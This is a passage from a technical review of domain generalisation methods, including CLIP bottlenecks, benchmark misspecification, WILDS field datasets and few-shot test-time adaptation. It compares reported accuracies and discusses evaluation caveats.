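| Small CLIP, source validation | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Large CLIP, oracle | +0.9 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +3.7 | +0.9 |
| Large CLIP, source validation | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

Under oracle selection, the gain was about one or two points on most datasets. Under source validation, it nearly vanished on every dataset except DomainNet. The largest gain, 3.7 points on TerraIncognita, may be unrelated to the bottleneck. The small model's accuracy on that dataset rose from 29.6% to 36.2% with a bottleneck and to 36.4% without one, so the improvement came from the extra training.

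Ruan and colleagues defend oracle selection as the rule closest to their theory, in which a designer needs information about the target. They also argue that source validation favours networks that overfit the source domains, which obscures the bottleneck's effect. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that an engineer without target labels should not expect the gains reported under oracle selection.

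The reference row shows how much target data could help. The encoder trained on all domains was only 2.3 points better on PACS, but on TerraIncognita it reached 76.5% against 40.6%. This encoder had target labels as well as target images, so the gap does not show how much unlabelled images alone would help.

A comparison with DINO, the image-only model from the previous section, was meant to test how much captions matter. With the CAD bottleneck, DINO reached 76.1% on PACS, compared with 92.0% for the small CLIP model. However, DINO was trained on images from ImageNet, so the result cannot separate the effect of captions from that of CLIP's larger and more varied set of images.

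### The entropy bottleneck on web data

The CAD bottleneck needs domain labels, which web images lack, so Ruan and colleagues used the entropy bottleneck with image-caption pairs from LAION-400M. To imitate training CLIP with a bottleneck from the start, they froze the large CLIP model and trained a small network on top of it, both with and without the bottleneck. They then trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and tested it on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts.

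| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of seven shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP as it was | 75.2% | 52.6% |
| Further training, no bottleneck | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| Further training, entropy bottleneck | 74.2% | 51.3% |

The bottleneck improved results on all seven datasets, by between 0.2 and 2.7 points. But the further training lowered performance by more than the bottleneck raised it, so CLIP without further training gave the best result. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the LAION data and to being unable to retrain the whole model. The experiment supports the claim that the bottleneck improves this kind of further training. They did not test whether using it from the start would improve CLIP itself.

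### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

The best domain generalisation methods now outperform ordinary training (ERM), whereas the methods tested in DomainBed nearly tied with it. When Teterwak and colleagues started every method from the same CLIP-style model, pretrained on LAION-400M, several beat ERM by more than ten points on the five image collections.

They also split the target images into two groups at a cosine similarity of 0.21 between the model's representations of the image and its class name, measured before any further training. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, where the class name often appeared as text in the picture.

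| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on all domains, target included | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, which matches features across the source domains, was no better than ERM. The methods that beat ERM keep the network close to the pretrained model. MIRO does this for the network's features, and CLIPood for its weights and outputs. ERM scored six points lower than the pretrained model it started from, so ordinary training had destroyed useful features. Much of the lead over ERM therefore comes from preserving what the model learned in pretraining.

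Teterwak and colleagues used the same starting model and datasets for every method, but they used the settings that each method's developers recommended. DomainBed had instead given every method an equal search for settings. A more careful search might have found settings that reduced forgetting under ERM.

They conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and learn few new general features from the source domains. CLIPood's fall from 84.7% to 57.1% seems to support this, but poorly matched images are also harder to classify. They often show small objects in cluttered scenes, and even models trained on the target domain did much worse on them. TerraIncognita also distorts the averages, because every method was far behind target training there. On the other four datasets, CLIPood trailed target training by 0.4 points on well-matched images and 7.6 on poorly matched ones, a clear difference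 that still supports a weaker form of the conclusion.

Pretraining also makes it uncertain whether a target domain is really unseen, as the experiments that removed drawings from the training data showed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) treats pretrained weights as a possible leak of test information. It proposes starting from networks pretrained without labels, since most of the usual datasets are too small for training from scratch.

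Researchers continue to report gains from newer methods. Wei and colleagues, whose comparison of contrastive pairs was described earlier, report that their full method beats the best previous methods on five benchmarks. The method combines contrastive pairs from different domains with a term that ties the network to its pretrained representation. They added this term because images of the same class from the source and target domains were already connected in the pretrained model.

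*Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* (ICML 2026) stays closer to the original idea of invariance. It represents each class in each domain as a flat, low-dimensional subspace of the feature space. Training rotates the subspaces for the same class into alignment, while a second term stops them from collapsing and losing the differences between classes. The paper claims performance on DomainBed that is "competitive with strong DG baselines", which is a weaker claim than outperforming them.

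Concern about unequal conditions has also spread to models that combine several types of input. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares nine such methods using the same networks, data splits, settings and selection rule.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the problem

ERM might do well in these comparisons because invariance doesn't help, or because the tests don't contain the failures that invariance is supposed to prevent. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second explanation.

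Spurious correlations help prediction in the source domain but may not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an example from chest X-rays. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

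A test exposes such a model only if the correlation changes enough. Suppose one model uses the lung and is right 80% of the time at every hospital, while another uses only the tube and is right 90% of the time in the source. If the tube indicates the right answer 85% of the time at the target hospital, the second model still scores higher, even though the correlation has weakened. The test correctly ranks the first model higher only if that figure falls below 80%. Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* likewise requires the correlation to reverse or weaken enough in the target.

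Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. When a test does not meet these conditions, models with higher source accuracy tend to have higher target accuracy too, a pattern called accuracy on the line that disappears when the conditions hold. They found this pattern in most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations, and that ERM's success on them is little evidence of such robustness.

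The datasets are still useful despite this criticism. A model can fail on TerraIncognita because the pictures look unfamiliar, even when no correlation has reversed, and an engineer would want to know about that too. Ye (2022), in *OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization*, likewise sorted benchmarks by two kinds of shift and found that methods that were strong on one kind had limitations on the other.

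### Results when a shortcut reverses

If the criticism is right, invariance methods should do better on tests where a misleading correlation reverses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) supports this for text. The study added shortcuts to three datasets in three ways: the label produced the shortcut, a hidden factor influenced both, or the selection of examples linked them. When the shortcut reversed in the target, IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. However, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

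Those losses also explain why source validation can hide the benefit, since anyone using it to choose between networks would pick the ERM network in all nine cases.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data. Domain generalisation methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlations were extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlations.

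IRM's advantage over ERM can also shrink with more training data. In a version of ColoredMNIST used in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM reached 72.0% and ERM 69.0% with 500 training examples, compared with 82.0% for a network given only grey digits. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91.0%, ERM 90.0% and the grey-digit network 93.0%. The paper attributes the success of invariance methods on ColoredMNIST to the misleading signal being simple and changing strongly between domains. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs and drawings are subtler and involve many features at once, which makes them harder for these methods to isolate.

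Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the target error into components to find where the methods fail. Some methods made the representation invariant across the training domains but not in new ones. In other cases, pursuing invariance made the representation worse.

### Averages and the worst domain

Benchmark tables usually report averages across domains, but a method with a higher average can perform worse on its worst domain. On VLCS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare their ERM results with the published results for the G2DM method.

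| Method | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.7% | 64.3% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| G2DM | 95.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 71.1% | 75.9% | 67.6% |

ERM has the higher average, but G2DM does better on the hardest domain, so the ranking can depend on which of these measures is used. The two results come from different implementations, so they are not enough to determine which method is better.

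On ColoredMNIST, the average hides very low accuracy on one domain. With source validation, nearly every method in DomainBed averaged about 52%, which looks like guessing. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), none of them exceeded 10.5% on the domain where the colours are reversed. ERM therefore averaged about 72% on the other two domains.

Whether adding training domains narrows this gap depends on which domains are added. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to ColoredMNIST. The worst accuracy stayed far below the median when colour correlated with the label in the same direction as in the majority of domains, but the two were much closer when the new domain reversed that correlation.

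Even the accuracy on a single domain is an average over its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test images. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 60% to 75% on two fifths of the images but lowers it from 70% to 65% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 69%, even though the new model does worse on most of the images. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, but the researchers report that the images in theirs share recognisable content.

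Leaving out each PACS domain in turn produces four networks, each trained on a different set of source domains and tested only on the domain left out. The lowest accuracy in such a benchmark table is therefore not the worst-case domain risk of any one network. Yu recommends testing each trained network on several domains, which would at least show how much its accuracy varies.

A handful of test domains would still reveal little about rare failures, just as four training hospitals would probably miss a rare scanner. The hospital calculation also assumed random sampling, but photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches were not sampled at random from a population of styles.

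## Field data and partial access to the target

Researchers created most of the shifts in the benchmark comparisons, either by combining photographs with drawings or by recolouring digits. Data from hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellites contain shifts that nobody designed. People who work with such data often know something about the target. For example, they may know how hospitals differ, have unlabelled slides from the new hospital, or be able to ask a pathologist to label fifty patches.

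### Nothing known about the target

Koh and colleagues built WILDS from datasets on which models trained in the ordinary way perform much worse after a shift. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop in performance, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often a change of domain reduces performance.

As with the tumour slides in the first section, we need to check that the new domain isn't simply harder. For iWildCam, the wildlife photographs, the researchers divided the cameras at random between training and testing, so both groups should be about equally difficult. The macro F1 score, which counts rare species as much as common ones, was 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. According to earlier work described in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), one reason is that a fixed camera photographs the same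 background repeatedly, and models learn to rely on it.

FMoW, a collection of satellite images showing 62 kinds of land use, allows a stricter comparison. Models learn to identify the land use from images taken before 2013, and the score is their accuracy on later images from the region where they do worst. Ordinary training reached 32.3%. Including some later images in the training set raised the score to 48.6%, so the later images are not too difficult for the network.

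Invariance methods did not close these gaps.

| Method | Wildlife (macro F1) | Tumour (accuracy) | Satellite (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.0 | 70.3% | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 32.8 | 59.5% | 31.7% |
| IRM | 15.1 | 64.2% | 30.0% |
| GroupDRO | 23.9 | 68.4% | 30.8% |

The tumour results varied by six to eight points between runs, so they do not reliably rank the methods. But CORAL was the only method to beat ERM, and it did so only on the wildlife data, by less than two points.

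WILDS also includes a text classifier that predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews by people absent from the training data. Its accuracy averaged 71.9%, but was 53.8% or lower for the tenth of reviewers it classified least accurately. Koh and colleagues found similar disparities among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, so the low accuracy comes from differences between people rather than from their absence from the training data. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO did not improve it.

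### Knowing how domains differ

An engineer without target data may still know which differences between domains to expect. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, point out that some features that vary between domains are useful for prediction. In wildlife photographs, where each camera is a domain, the exact position of the trees is irrelevant, but the habitat helps to identify the species, since wild elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. An encoder that removes everything specific to a camera removes the habitat information along with the tree positions.

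They analyse this in a linear model. The output for an image from camera $d$ is

$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{hab}}^\top \mu_{\text{hab}}^{(d)}+\varepsilon,$$

where $x_{\text{obj}}$ describes the animal and $\mu_{\text{hab}}^{(d)}$ the habitat. The learner sees only noisy measurements of the habitat, along with noisy measurements of background details that have no effect on $y$. There are $p$ habitat and background features in total. Each varies between cameras with variance $\tau^2$ and within a camera with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$.

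With few cameras, a learner uses the background details because they identify the camera and therefore its habitat. Let $V=\tau^2\|\beta_{\text{hab}}\|^2$ be the variance in $y$ due to habitat. With unlimited photographs from each of $D$ cameras, the expected risk at new cameras exceeds the lowest achievable risk by the following amounts.

- **Ordinary training:** at least $\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}V\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$, if $D<p$.
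- **Randomising all features that vary between cameras:** exactly $\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}V$, however many cameras there are.
- **Randomising only the irrelevant ones:** an amount that shrinks roughly like $\log D/D$, once $D$ is large enough relative to the number of habitat features.

With $V=1$, $\gamma^2=10$, five habitat features, 500 irrelevant ones and 200 cameras, the excess risk is at least 0.55 for ordinary training, at least 0.91 if we randomise all the features, and at most 0.06 if we randomise only the irrelevant ones. Randomising all the features makes the learner perform as badly as it would with no information about the habitat. This method can still be better than ordinary training when data are scarce. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total, it had lower error than ordinary training with few domains but higher error with many.

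To test this on real data, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from other training cameras, as Qu and Xie later did. In the targeted version, they used only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed the animal's species, which roughly preserves the habitat. They also pasted bird calls onto recordings from the same region or from any region. The table gives the macro F1 score in new domains.

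| Augmentation | Wildlife | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any training background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Matching background | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Preserving the habitat helped on both datasets, but more than half of the gain on each came from varying the background at all. The best of the other methods, which included generic augmentations, DANN, CORAL and IRM, reached 33.3 on wildlife and 31.8 on birdsong. On tumour patches, the best alternative reached 75.3%, about 15 points below random stain colours. Varying backgrounds and stain colours helped less when training started from a large CLIP model, raising results from 96.0% to 97.1% on tumour patches and from 43.5 to 45.5 on wildlife.

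This kind of knowledge determines which features the predictor should ignore, much as knowing the possible directions of shift did in the gene-expression test. It does not protect against differences that nobody anticipated. For example, training a network on images with random stain colours will not make it robust to a scanner that blurs the image.

### Unlabelled target data

Unlabelled data can reveal differences that the engineer did not foresee. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets. They compared representation-alignment methods with two other approaches, Noisy Student and SwAV. Noisy Student trains a first network on the labelled data, uses its predictions as labels for the unlabelled images, and trains a second network on both. SwAV is a form of contrastive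 pre-training. All methods in the table, including ERM, used the same strong augmentations. The tumour and satellite data included unlabelled images from the target domains, while the unlabelled wildlife images came only from 3,215 other cameras.

| Method | Tumour | Satellite | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9 |
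| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0 |
| ERM with labels for the added images | not reported | 58.7% | 44.0 |

Aligning source and target did not beat ERM on any of these datasets. The same implementation of DANN beat ERM on a shift from photographs to sketches, so success on sketches does not reliably predict success on field data. Noisy Student and SwAV helped where target images were available, but little or not at all elsewhere.

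The last row separates the value of target images from the value of their labels, which the PACS experiment of Ruan and colleagues could not do. On satellite images, unlabelled target data raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points. Labels for the same images raised it by 23.9 points, but required labelling about 173,000 images. The wildlife result is more encouraging for an engineer who has no access to the target domain, because labelling photographs from additional cameras raised the score by nearly 12 points even though none of those cameras was a test camera.

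Further pre-training on the target reviewers' unlabelled Amazon reviews did not improve 10th-percentile accuracy, which was 53.9%, compared with 54.2% for ERM. Using labels for those reviews raised it only to 56.4%.

### Choosing among source rules

An engineer can use target inputs to decide which source domains to trust, instead of using them to train a representation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method called LADDER in *Chaos Is a LADDER*. They assume that the labelling rule may differ between domains but that domains with a similar style have similar rules.

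1. Train one encoder for content, which should contain no domain information, and another for style, which should contain as much as possible.
2. Freeze both encoders and fit a separate classifier on the content features of each source domain.
3. Compute the distance between the distribution of styles in the unlabelled target images and the distribution in each source domain.
4. Keep the $K$ nearest sources and weight each in proportion to $\exp(-\text{distance}/T)$, where the constant $T$ controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate.
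5. Average the scores of their classifiers with these weights, and predict the class with the highest result.

The assumption about style takes the place of target labels. It fails if, for example, a hospital changes its definition of a disease but keeps its scanner. Even when it holds, some source domain must resemble the target. Jiang and colleagues prove an error bound that contains the term $(K/E)^{1/m}$, where $E$ is the number of source domains and $m$ is the number of dimensions in which style distributions vary. If $m=5$, halving this term at a fixed $K$ requires 32 times as many sources.

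On FMoW, LADDER reached 50.2% average accuracy, compared with 46.7% for ERM. Giving every source classifier the same weight reached 49.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on target data. The weights mattered much more on wildlife photographs, where they raised accuracy from 44.4% to 61.7%. But LADDER's macro F1 score there was only 11.6, about the same as ERM's 11.2, so the weighting seems to have helped mainly with common species. ARM-CML, which gives the network an average of features from the target images, scored 14.7. All these scores are far below those in WILDS, partly because the experiment used only 64 training cameras.

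### When a batch of inputs helps

Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. A patient with the finding is probably ill at a hospital where half of all patients are ill, but probably healthy at one where only one in ten is. One patient's data cannot show which kind of hospital it came from, but data from a batch of patients can. Among 100 unlabelled patients, about 50 have the finding at the first kind of hospital and about 26 at the second. A model trained on data from both kinds of hospital can learn to use that difference.

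Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that a batch $S$ can improve the ideal prediction of $Y$ from $X$ only under two conditions, where $D$ is the domain:

- The batch reveals something about the domain that the input alone does not: $I(D;S\mid X)>0$.
- The domain changes the probability of the label for a given input: $I(Y;D\mid X)>0$.

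If the batch identifies the domain with certainty, the second condition is also sufficient. The second condition fails under covariate shift, so the batch cannot improve an ideal predictor, though it might still help an imperfect one.

Both conditions can be tested on the training domains, and they fail on some familiar benchmarks. On PACS, one image is enough to identify the style. On OfficeHome, a batch helps to identify the domain, but giving the classifier the correct domain did not improve its predictions. As expected, a model with access to a batch did no better than an ordinary one on either dataset.

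A batch can also show that a domain is new. Müller and colleagues tested this on ColoredMNIST with an ordinary network and one that uses only shape. They used the ordinary network when a batch looked familiar and the shape network when it did not. This gave 84.1% accuracy in the training domains and 73.1% in the domain with reversed colours. When they judged novelty from single images, accuracy in the reversed domain was only 14.0%. However, the batch does not show which features to trust in the new domain, and the researchers took the shape network as given.

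### Learning to use context

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) train a transformer to predict each label from the current input and the earlier unlabelled inputs from the same domain, in *Context is Environment*. The transformer needs no further training in the target domain. They prove that, in an idealised setting, its predictions in a familiar domain approach the best ones for that domain as the context grows.

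New domains require a further condition. In the model, the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, and the class proportions, means and covariances describe a domain. Swapping the two classes in each training domain gives a set of swapped copies. There is a context-based learner that predicts optimally in every new domain whose description is closer to that of a training domain than to that of any swapped copy.

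For example, suppose class 0 is centred at −1 and class 1 at 1 in training, and the unlabelled inputs at a new hospital form clusters around −0.8 and 1.2. The learner will get the labels right if class 0 is the lower cluster and backwards if it is the upper one. The inputs look the same in both cases, so more unlabelled inputs cannot resolve the ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues used the same ambiguity to argue against aligned representations.

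The method worked well on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each writer is a domain. Context should help because one writer's "1" can look like another's "l". Providing 100 earlier characters from a new writer raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 87.8%, and accuracy for the worst writer from 59.8% to 70.6%. ERM averaged 79.3%, with 59.0% for the worst writer.

On the tumour task, the transformer with context reached 90.8% accuracy at the new hospital, against 68.6% for ERM. Its advantage did not come from information about the target, because it reached 92.0% without context. It did equally well when its training contexts mixed patches from different hospitals. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better features.

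### Adapting from sixteen images

Recent methods adapt CLIP using a few unlabelled images. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) introduced one such method, L2C, which keeps CLIP frozen and supplements its features. In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) train a second network to produce a small correction to CLIP's weights from up to 16 target images. They compare it with these methods and with DA-MergeLoRA, which learns a correction for each source domain and combines the corrections based on the target images.

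| Method | CLIP model | Wildlife (macro F1) | Satellite (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Smaller | 35.2 | 39.4% |
| L2C | Smaller | 35.2 | 40.9% |
| DA-MergeLoRA | Smaller | 33.6 | 52.3% |
| Proposal2Adapter | Smaller | 39.2 | 46.5% |
| L2C | Larger | 48.6 | 46.7% |

The gains over ERM vary by dataset. DA-MergeLoRA is 13 points ahead of ERM on satellite images and slightly behind it on wildlife images. The Proposal2Adapter row shows the version that averages the codes of the target images and then computes one correction from the average.

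With four target images instead of 16, this version kept 97% of its wildlife score. With one image it kept 87%, or about 34.0, which is below ERM. Images from the wrong camera lowered the score by 23.5 points, which shows that the network uses the target images. That loss is far larger than the four-point gain over ERM, so an engineer who mixed up two cameras would be much better off without adaptation.

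More source domains made adaptation more useful. Kamakshidasan and colleagues added 1,264 labelled cameras to the original 212, none of them test cameras. The version that computes a correction for each image and then averages the corrections improved from 37.8 to 44.4. In a related control that used images from the wrong camera, the score hardly changed (16.4 to 17.6) as the number of training cameras grew from 53 to 1,476, so the extra cameras mainly taught the network to use target images. The extra cameras also brought more data and more variety, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of cameras.

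### A few target labels

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theory suggests that a few target labels can be enough to choose between existing predictors. Suppose one classifier is right on 90% of target patches and another on 75%, and their errors are independent. On 50 randomly chosen labelled patches, the better classifier has about a 97% chance of getting more right than the other. Oracle selection is legitimate here because the engineer then deploys the chosen classifier on the rest of the target's patches.

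The examples have to represent the target. Fifty patches from one slide are much less informative than fifty from different slides, because patches from the same slide come from the same patient and share the same staining. This may be one reason the gain from adding a single annotated slide varied so much between runs in Koh and colleagues' tumour experiment. A small sample can also miss rare classes. If a species appears in 1% of a camera's photographs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

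Active learning reduces the amount of labelling needed by having the model choose which images people label. *Standing on Open Shoulders* describes an earlier study in which 14,100 labels chosen this way were enough to match the best accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million wildlife photographs. That is less than half a percent of the images, but it may still be far more than a project with a few new cameras can label.

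*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that treating wildlife photographs as an unseen-domain problem does not match what ecologists need, and instead studies adaptation over a camera's whole deployment. A camera often stays in one place for months, so an ecologist can label some of its first photographs and use them to help classify the rest. Those labels may not show how well the model will perform in another season, when the vegetation and the animals have changed.
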